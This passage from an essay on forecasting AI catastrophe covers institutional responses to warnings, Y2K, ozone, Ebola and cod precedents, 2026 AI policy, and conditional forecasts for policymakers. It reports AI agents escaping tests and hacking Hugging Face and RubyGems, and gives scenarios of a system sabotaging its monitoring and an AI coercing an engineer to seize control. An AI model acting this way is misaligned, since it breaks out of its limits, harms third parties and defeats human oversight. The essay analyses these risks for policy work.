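A more pessimistic objection is that institutions already serve the public poorly. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. Kulveit and colleagues, however, begin from the premise that economies and governments are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If governments were ignoring the public long before AI, forecasters who start from that premise may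 be too optimistic about how institutions will react.

This evidence covers only the United States, though, and stops in 2002. Politicians who ignore voters on taxes might still respond to a threat to their own lives. The objection is stronger for gradual disempowerment, because powerful people might expect to profit from it for years.

### Slow machines and slow governments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a much calmer forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but left people in charge. Like Jedlička, they reject technological determinism.

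They expect AI's effects to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product, and organizations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned them around production lines, and nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a clear rise in productivity. If institutions adopt AI as slowly, that delay also gives them time to adapt.

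Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can stop companies from competing by cutting corners, as it has in many industries, if it makes the companies pay for the harm they cause. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its license and fell behind. But they admit that regulators have been slow to deal with social media. People can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still argue about which social problems social media causes.

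This suggests that society will react better to some AI dangers than to others. An AI agent that hacks a company leaves an obvious victim and a developer to blame. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no single culprit, and people might argue for decades about whether it was happening.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor base that claim partly on a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A survey that old is weak evidence of how quickly organizations will adopt the far more capable systems of late 2026.

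AI can also do harm before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system would have to do well on less important tasks before people trusted it with serious decisions. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, and nobody had trusted them with access to that company. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker using AI doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it.

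Their plan for such dangers is to make society more resilient to attacks, whatever their source. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, for example, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. They prefer this to restricting which AI models companies may release, because they think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and give governments too much power.

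Resilience requires governments to do a lot of ordinary work well, and Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident about this. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the world's preparations for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". But in their May 2026 essay, he and Kapoor call government action on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislators, agencies and private organizations to cooperate, and the American government has accumulated so many procedures and ways to block decisions that it struggles to make this happen. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency rules, which people on both sides of the debate support.

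This weakens their case, because a society with decades to adapt still has to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments don't improve, they may have to adopt harsher, less effective measures. Society would then react, as critics of the bleak forecasts expect, but too late and in the wrong way.

### What the assumption does to the number

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year. If nothing changes, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the total risk is about 64%.

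Now suppose institutions react after five years and halve the yearly risk to 2.5%. The total risk becomes

1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.975¹⁵) = 47%

If institutions decay instead, and the yearly risk doubles to 10%, the total is

1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.90¹⁵) = 84%

| What institutions do | Yearly risk, years 1–5 | Yearly risk, years 6–20 | Total risk over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay the same | 5% | 5% | 64% |
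| React and halve the risk | 5% | 2.5% | 47% |
| Decay, and the risk doubles | 5% | 10% | 84% |

Dropping the assumption that institutions stay the same can raise or lower the forecast. A critic who wants a lower probability of catastrophe has to argue that institutions are more likely to improve than to decay, not just that they will change.

The timing matters too. If institutions halve the risk only after year 15, the total is 59%, not much lower than if they had done nothing. Even if they remove all the danger after year five, the first five years carry a risk of 23%.

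A forecaster who thinks institutions are equally likely to improve or decay should average 47% and 84%, which gives about 66%, close to the 64% from assuming no change. Assuming no change can therefore produce a reasonable estimate when nobody knows which way institutions will go. But a forecaster who publishes only the 64% leaves out the difference of 37 percentage points between improvement and decay, which would be a strong reason to strengthen institutions.

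### Can both criticisms be right?

Critics often say both that bleak forecasts discourage people and that forecasters underestimate how people will react, but each criticism weakens the other. If society reliably responds to warnings by acting to reduce the danger, there is little reason to fear that a warning will paralyze it. And if bleak forecasts do paralyze people, a forecaster who assumes that nobody will act is less mistaken.

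Both criticisms can still be partly right. Return to the 20-year example and ignore the possibility of decay. Suppose that, if nobody publishes a forecast, there is a 60% chance that institutions will react and halve the yearly risk after year five. The overall risk is then

(60% × 47%) + (40% × 64%) = 54%

A forecaster who assumes that institutions will stay the same publishes a risk of 64%. If publishing this figure discourages enough people to cut the chance of a reaction from 60% to 50%, the overall risk rises by two points, to about 56%. The published figure is still eight points too high.

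The more the forecast discourages a reaction, the more harm it does and the smaller its error. If it prevents any reaction, the risk rises to 64% and the forecast is exactly right. In these cases, the harm and the error add up to ten points. A critic can divide those points between the two complaints but can't count all ten under both. If the forecast makes a reaction more likely, it does no harm, and its error is greater than ten points.

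The experiments on bleak messages found little sign that a high probability alone makes people give up. That counts against the first criticism, but it doesn't establish the second, because people who haven't given up may still fail to get their government to act.

Critics could also say that people discouraged by forecasts would still respond to events. Governments might ignore every prediction about AI and then pass strict laws after a serious attack. This view is consistent, but such laws help only if a smaller disaster comes before the fatal one.

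## How institutions have responded to past warnings and to AI

History offers some evidence on whether societies act when they see a disaster coming. But if a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the warning worked. To tell whether it did, we also need to know what the forecasters assumed people would do, and whether the response came early enough to explain the outcome.

### The year-2000 computer fault

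Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a program could mistake 2000 for 1900. Small failures came long before the date. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992, because a computer had stored her birth year only as "88". In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one plant forward to December 31, 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Many people feared that thousands of systems would fail at once and that electricity, water and bank records would be lost. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, called the fault a "worldwide collective crisis".

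American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, and very little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate's Y2K committee, listed late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. The committee concluded that the money had been necessary.

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he notes that Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999 and that many small American firms were unprepared, yet both Italy and these firms had few problems. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to spread concern, expected 35% of failures to come during 1999, but none had been reported in a critical system. Quiggin thinks most organizations could have waited and repaired whatever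 broke.

Some of the committee's own figures support him. Experts had projected that 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines would fail, and later testing put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. But Italy's quiet January is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries that started late could copy other people's repairs, and many organizations set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, but reliable news services had found many there. The committee also thought that forecasters had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999, which is an example of sleepwalk bias.

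Thomas and Quiggin both had reputations to protect, since Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services and Quiggin had been writing skeptical columns since 1998. The Y2K danger was probably real for much financial and administrative software, and greatly exaggerated for lifts and power stations.

### Averted, or never there?

On January 3, 2000, the host of the American news program Democracy Now! (2000) said that the government might call the quiet Y2K weekend "what prevention looks like", while others might call it hype. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which better preparation for a disaster leaves less to see afterward and makes the warning look more foolish. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

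The paradox can hurt a forecaster's reputation, but it protects officials who spend too much. Quiggin points out that these officials can credit their repairs whenever nothing goes wrong, while an official who advises against repairs takes the blame if something breaks.

A quiet outcome does little to show which side was right. Suppose you thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the danger was real, and that preparations would stop a real danger 90% of the time. After a quiet outcome, the probability that the danger was real is still

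(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

Now suppose that a country that didn't prepare also comes through unharmed, and that it would have had only a 20% chance of doing so if the danger were real. The probability drops to

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 15%

This is why Quiggin's case depends so much on Italy, and on whether Italy was really unprepared. If AI never causes a catastrophe, we won't be able to compare our world with one that took no precautions. The best remaining evidence will come from smaller accidents and from tests like Chrysler's, in which people deliberately provoke a failure.

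### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, issued its first global statement on the risk a year later (WMO, 2025). But governments agreed on international limits only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 46 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999, and they later tightened it several times, according to a timeline by Quartz.

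The treaty worked. By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to WMO's *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*. If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), although the hole also varies from year to year with the weather.

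Recovery may take longer than that. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions of these chemicals are delaying recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), such chemicals and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

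The evidence that the danger existed is much clearer for ozone than for Y2K, because scientists measured the chemistry in laboratories and in the atmosphere. It is harder to say how much harm the treaty prevented. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without any regulation, which lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers.

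Newman and colleagues assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, even while the ozone layer collapsed. Governments would surely have acted before 2065. The 67% ozone loss is therefore a forecast of what would happen if nobody ever reacted, and the Montreal Protocol deserves credit only for the difference between its result and what a later, weaker treaty would have achieved.

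### Ebola

In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published two conditional forecasts in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They calculated that without further action or changes in people's behavior, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million counting unreported ones. But if by late December about 70% of patients were in treatment units, or in other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone, the epidemic would be almost over by January 20.

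They also estimated the effect of delay. In one scenario, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if countries began expanding treatment on September 23. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later led to 10,184 new cases a day by January 20.

International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) put "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January" in its headline but stated the forecast's condition only in the article. The article also reported that the CDC's director was optimistic that the prediction would not come true. The published forecast called the higher figures very unlikely if countries carried out the measures they had just promised.

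CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2015) compares the forecast with the cases reported by December 27, 2014.

| Country | Forecast without further action | Reported cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | About 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | About 7,600 | 9,409 |

The forecast influenced governments. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later review of the CDC's work, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues say it was one of the reasons American officials recommended a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion.

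Liberia had over 200,000 fewer cases than forecast, but much of that gap probably came from efforts already under way and from changes in how Liberians cared for the sick and buried the dead, rather than from the warning. New cases peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September, before the forecast came out. People close to the danger seem to have reacted before most of the foreign money arrived. The review estimates that treatment units, isolation and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases in Liberia between September 23 and October 31. The full benefit was larger, because those people would have infected others.

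People in Sierra Leone also reacted and received foreign help, yet the country had 24% more cases than the forecast for doing nothing. A forecast that leaves out people's reactions can still be too low if it gets something else wrong.

### Cod and the climate

Inshore fishermen in Newfoundland warned during the 1980s that the northern cod were disappearing. Official estimates of the stock had been too high for years. When government scientists lowered them, ministers cut the catch by less than the scientists advised, because fishing towns depended on it. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 Canada closed the fishery. The closure was planned to last two years but lasted more than 30, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Ministers had seen the danger by the end, but an early cut would have hurt voters immediately, and the benefit was years away.

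The response to warnings about climate change has been a partial failure. In 2015 governments agreed to pursue a 1.5°C limit on warming. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of that limit "inevitable" after "decades of insufficient climate action", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Investment in clean energy has made the worst outcomes less likely, so governments have not ignored the warnings, but they have acted too slowly to meet their own target.

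A late response to climate change still does some good, because 2°C of warming is less harmful than 3°C. Partial measures might also help against gradual disempowerment. They would not help against the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because a society that responded a year too late would be no better off than one that never responded.

### Why famous cases mislead

These five warnings can't show how often societies act in time. People remember them because they were dramatic, and few people write histories of warnings that led to routine fixes or turned out to be unfounded. Anyone with a point to make can also pick the example that supports it, such as the ozone layer or the cod. A fairer sample might be every warning that national science academies issued in the 1980s.

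Extinction creates a further bias. Imagine 200 planets, each facing three dangers that could wipe out its people. On 100 careful planets, people avert each danger 99% of the time. On 100 careless ones, they avert it half the time. About 97 careful planets and 12 careless ones survive all three dangers. Historians on every surviving planet, careful or careless, find that their ancestors averted all three.

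Any survivor could say "we have always pulled through before." Humanity's perfect record of survival adds no information beyond the fact that people are alive to record it, and philosophers disagree about how much anyone can infer from that. Smaller disasters are better evidence because they leave survivors who can count the failures as well as the successes, and the record in these cases is mixed.

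### AI in 2026

Both incidents and forecasts caused alarm over AI in 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also got into RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry relies on. Futrelle reports that researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal login details, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". But Futrelle credits Coxon's warning with setting off a new round of demands in Washington.

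Since August 2, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, so the alarm in September did not cause them.

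The Commission is beginning to use its powers in response to incidents. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts research. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not cover those tests.

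In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed to meet company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The stated reason was a measured fault in one model rather than a forecast of extinction, though companies test for such faults partly because people predicted them. The decision applied only to OpenAI, which released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

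**Anthropic.** Anthropic acted on what it expected to happen. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Of all these measures, the delay is the one most likely to have been caused by a forecast. But it binds only Anthropic, which can end it at will, and outside forecasters expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

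**The midterm elections.** AI was a newly prominent issue in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Voters can see all of these without believing any forecast of extinction. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It argues that strong AI laws have become much more likely. The election result does not bind AI companies, and a new federal law would still need President Trump's signature.

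In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The forecasts probably had some influence on the bill, since it is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares have asked for and appeared in the same month as the insiders' warnings. It is not law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

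**The United States and China.** After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has published a binding commitment.

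In September, after an earlier summit, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel suggests that the negotiators were thinking about the summer's hacks. But the two governments also had military reasons to talk, and nobody has shown that forecasts of extinction brought them together.

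A forecast that institutions would do nothing about AI would already be wrong. But the measures that have slowed anyone down so far are ones that AI companies adopted themselves and can reverse.

### What makes a timely response more likely

| Danger | Was the harm visible early? | Was there a cheap substitute or remedy? | How many had to act? | How much time was there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
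| Y2K | Yes, in tests and small failures | A remedy, but an expensive one | Millions of organizations | Years, with a fixed deadline |
| Ozone | Yes, once the hole appeared | Yes, for most uses | A few large producers and their governments | Decades |
| Ebola | Yes | Yes, isolation and safe burial | Three countries and their donors | Weeks |
| Cod | Poorly, because fish are hard to count | No, for the fishing towns | Mainly one government | Years |
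| Climate | Slowly | Not for decades | Almost everyone | Decades |
| AI | Hacks, yes; loss of control, perhaps not | No | A few leading companies and their governments | Unknown |

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, which is a clear advantage. But having few actors wasn't enough to save the cod, and the Y2K repairs got done even though they involved millions. It may matter more whether those who act also benefit. A bank that repaired its software protected its own accounts, whatever other banks did, whereas a skipper who left cod in the sea left them for somebody else to catch. An AI company that slows down alone is in much the same position as the skipper.

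The ozone treaty required little of consumers because refrigerators work without CFCs. The lack of a substitute for superintelligence is probably the greatest obstacle to a similar treaty on AI. Narrower AI systems might be enough for medicine or weather forecasting, but they would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for military supremacy.

Some of the harm from AI is already visible. Investigators and regulators responded quickly to the hacks of 2026, much as negotiators responded to the ozone hole. Gradual disempowerment, however, might never produce such an obvious warning.

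Nobody knows how much time governments have to act on AI. They signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone 13 years after the first scientific warning but only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. If the hack of July 2026 moved governments as quickly as the hole did, they would sign an AI treaty in the summer of 2028. After signing the Montreal Protocol, countries had another 12 years to cut CFCs by half.

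## How to state AI risk to policymakers

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the CDC gave officials two forecasts, one assuming no further action and one assuming most patients were isolated. Officials who ask about AI usually get a single number or a warning, so they learn that somebody is worried but not which of their options would help.

### One forecast in four forms

Suppose an adviser thinks people will probably lose control of AI permanently by 2040, and she has considered three things governments might do. The numbers in this example are invented.

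| What governments do | How likely she thinks this is | Risk of permanent loss of control by 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond today's laws | 60% | 70% |
| The leading countries require outside testing and can block systems that fail | 30% | 55% |
| The United States and China limit the computing power that goes into training AI, and enforce the limit | 10% | 15% |

Her overall estimate is

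(60% × 70%) + (30% × 55%) + (10% × 15%) = 60%

She could report this to a minister in any of four forms:

1. A single probability: "There is a 60% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2040."
2. A warning: "Unless governments act, people will probably lose control of AI for good by 2040."
3. A set of conditional forecasts: "The risk is 70% under today's laws, 55% if the leading countries can block systems that fail outside tests, and 15% if the United States and China enforce a limit on training."
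4. A branching scenario: "In 2031 testers find that a company's newest system has been sabotaging its own monitoring. In one version, nobody has the legal power to stop the company, a rival is two months behind, and it carries on. By 2038 the system's successors run the power grid and the army, and people can't switch them off. In the other version, inspectors halt training the same day, Washington shows Beijing the evidence, and both countries stop training larger systems."

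A minister who is given a single probability of AI catastrophe can compare AI with pandemics or war and decide how much money and attention it deserves. If her adviser updates the figure every six months, she can also see whether the danger is growing. But she can't use it to choose between testing and a treaty. The probability also includes a guess about what governments will do, so if they have just agreed on compulsory testing, the figure is out of date and she can't work out the new one.

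The warning is easy to remember and may get AI onto the agenda. But the adviser hasn't explained what "act" means. A government could set up a committee, feel that it had acted, and leave the risk at 70%. The warning is also almost impossible to prove wrong, because governments always do something.

According to the conditional forecasts, the treaty would cut the risk by 55 points and testing by only 15, assuming that the policies themselves cause the difference. Which policy the minister should spend her year on also depends on her chance of getting each one. Suppose governments will do nothing new unless she pushes for it, and she is sure she could get the testing rules. If her chance of getting the treaty is *t*, trying for it cuts the risk by 55*t* points on average. This beats testing only if *t* is above 15/55, or about 27%. She therefore needs her diplomats' estimate of *t* as well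 as the adviser's forecasts.

The branching scenario is most useful for finding holes in a plan. Officials can act it out and ask who could order a halt, how quickly that person would hear about the sabotage, and what they would show Beijing. But they can't tell from it how likely either version is. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story needs five events, and each has a 70% chance of following the one before, the story has about a 17% chance.

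A minister could also mistake an illustration for a prediction. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would clearly separate scenarios its users imagine from its forecast of the most likely future. An adviser could make the same distinction in a sentence at the top of the page.

### Why conditional forecasts help

Conditional forecasts can show what experts disagree about. Suppose another adviser accepts all three risk figures in the table but is 90% sure of a treaty, and expects compulsory testing if the treaty fails. His overall estimate is 19%. A minister who hears 60% from one adviser and 19% from the other might order more research on AI systems, even though the two advisers disagree only about politics.

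*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that experts' estimates of AI risk vary so much partly because some expect strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while others don't. Zhang and colleagues write that a single unconditional forecast can "hide disagreement and create false certainty".

People can also act on a conditional forecast without making it false. If governments sign the treaty and nothing goes wrong, the adviser may still have been right that the risk was 70% under today's laws. An adviser who had published only the 60% would look like an alarmist.

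This protection covers only the reactions included in the conditions. If the 70% figure frightens AI companies into slowing down voluntarily, the condition that governments do nothing still holds, but the risk is now lower than 70%. The adviser could add a forecast for a voluntary slowdown, but she can't anticipate every reaction.

### What is wrong with them

Most conditional forecasts have conditions that are never met. If governments sign the treaty, nobody will find out whether the risk without it was really 70%, so a careless forecaster may never be caught. Zhang and colleagues accept that no fact will settle some of these claims, and suggest provisional scores based on early signs and comparisons with other forecasters. The adviser could, for example, forecast how many serious AI incidents regulators will record in the next two years, with and without compulsory testing. But she could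 check only one of her two forecasts, and forecasters who agree may all be wrong.

The number of forecasts also grows quickly. Ten policies that a government can either adopt or reject make 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each one for three dates would take 3,072 forecasts. The adviser has to pick a few, which gives her a lot of influence. If she dislikes public funding for safety research, she can leave it out, and the minister may never think of it.

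Schubert's point that an unconditional prediction alarms people more than a conditional one is harder to answer. A minister who hears that there is "a 70% chance of catastrophe under today's laws" may worry less because her colleagues are already drafting a bill.

The adviser can avoid much of this by choosing a condition that is harder to dismiss, such as "if governments do everything they have promised so far, and nothing more". A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* thinks many apparently unconditional predictions are really about this sort of "default trajectory". If so, forecasters should state what they think the default includes.

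People also drop the conditions when they repeat a forecast, as happened when a headline announced 1.4 million Ebola cases. Putting the condition at the start of the sentence may help a little.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Lifland (2026) published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* the day after Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model. The AI Futures Project estimates there that if Anthropic continues its other research, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

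Lifland also estimated the effect of a waiting period before a company can use a newly finished model for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, and Dario Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Length of the wait | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
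| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are conditional forecasts that an official can use. They suggest that a waiting period would slow AI development more than postponing one training run would, and that a longer wait would slow it more than a shorter one.

An official can also compare these estimates with the delay Amodei says is needed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports his argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result doesn't confirm Lifland's.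 If that forecasting model is wrong, both estimates probably are too.

Lifland says the 60-to-90-day estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

All these forecasts are about time, so an official still has to judge how much a delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wanted its six weeks for work on security and alignment, and that work could be worth far more than three days. The AI Futures Project also has a position to defend, because it wants companies to pause AI research and governments to negotiate an international slowdown.

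The "two to three days" estimate is discouraging about one policy, but it doesn't suggest that every policy is futile. Lifland calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction and names measures that would do more, including longer waits and a deal with China. Without that context, the estimate could easily sound like a reason to give up on slowing AI down.

### How real documents describe the risk

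The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls AI's overall course "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It sets out several possible paths to 2030, including one on which progress slows or levels off, according to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These paths describe how fast the technology improves, so they don't show an official what a particular law would change.

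By design, the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The first full edition, in January 2025, emphasized that people's choices would decide AI's future, but an official who accepts this still has to find out which choices matter most. The 2026 edition is more useful for judging evidence. It describes the evidence as robust for some dangers, such as AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but relies more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers from future systems. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may choose measures that don't work and officials who wait for proof may be too late.

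The experts considered only evidence published before December 2025, more than seven months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined that attack in September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

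The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the attack had combined three conditions: an AI system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. Officials could address each condition without needing to estimate the probability of doom, by demanding better training methods, restricting what AI agents can do, or insisting on secure test environments. They would still have to find out which would help most.

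*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, splits into two branches when a committee decides whether to carry on. This split is its main strength, because an official can ask who would sit on such a committee in real life and whether the government would even know it was meeting. But the story has only two endings, neither attractive, and a reader could easily conclude that these are the only choices, though the writers said they were trying to predict events and weren't recommending either ending.

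Officials can use the group's more recent advice more directly, because the choice it offers depends on something they could observe, at least roughly. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume research, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing.

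*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intended it, if anyone. The five categories are omnicide intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals, by AI systems, and by no one. The paper illustrates each with one story. In the unintended case, machines gradually take over the economy and cover farmland with solar panels until people starve. In the case of states, rival countries program their drones to strike back automatically, and a border violation escalates into a world war.

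Critch and Tsimerman present these futures "not ... as inevitable, but as possibilities that we can work to avoid". They give no probabilities. They also deliberately leave out solutions, because any solution raises the political question of who should have the power to prevent omnicide. They aim to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and to make the subject less embarrassing to bring up.

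An official could use the five categories as a checklist. A ban on superintelligence, for example, might do little about the drones. The stories can also expose loopholes. In one, society allows the most general AI systems to affect only people who consent but lets narrower systems operate freely. A narrow system that runs a social media site then bribes and frightens an engineer into handing over a general system's code, and the two systems seize control of the internet. A law that applies only to "general" AI could leave a similar loophole.

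But officials can't use the catalogue to decide which danger deserves most of their budget. Readers also need to know how to avoid a disaster, not just that it is avoidable. In the experiments on fear, threats changed behavior most when people believed a remedy would work. Someone who reads five stories in which nearly everyone dies, with no account of what would have prevented the deaths, may end up more fatalistic than Critch and Tsimerman intended.

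On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. He read from a letter by the directors of the government's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "on the current course" AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

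This warning includes a condition and an expression of uncertainty, and Burnham read out both. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he also told the committee that he didn't want to create a sense "that all is doom". But much of this caution did not reach the public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, summarises his remarks as saying that we "could be approaching" a point at which AI improves itself without human direction. In the statement it offers for quotation, Burnham says that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

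Burnham paired the warning with four principles for an international agreement:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. These measures make his message much less fatalistic than a warning alone. But the principle that people can step in describes only the result everyone wants, not how to get it. An MP could reasonably have asked how much independent checks would reduce the risk if other countries didn't adopt them.

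### How officials read words and numbers

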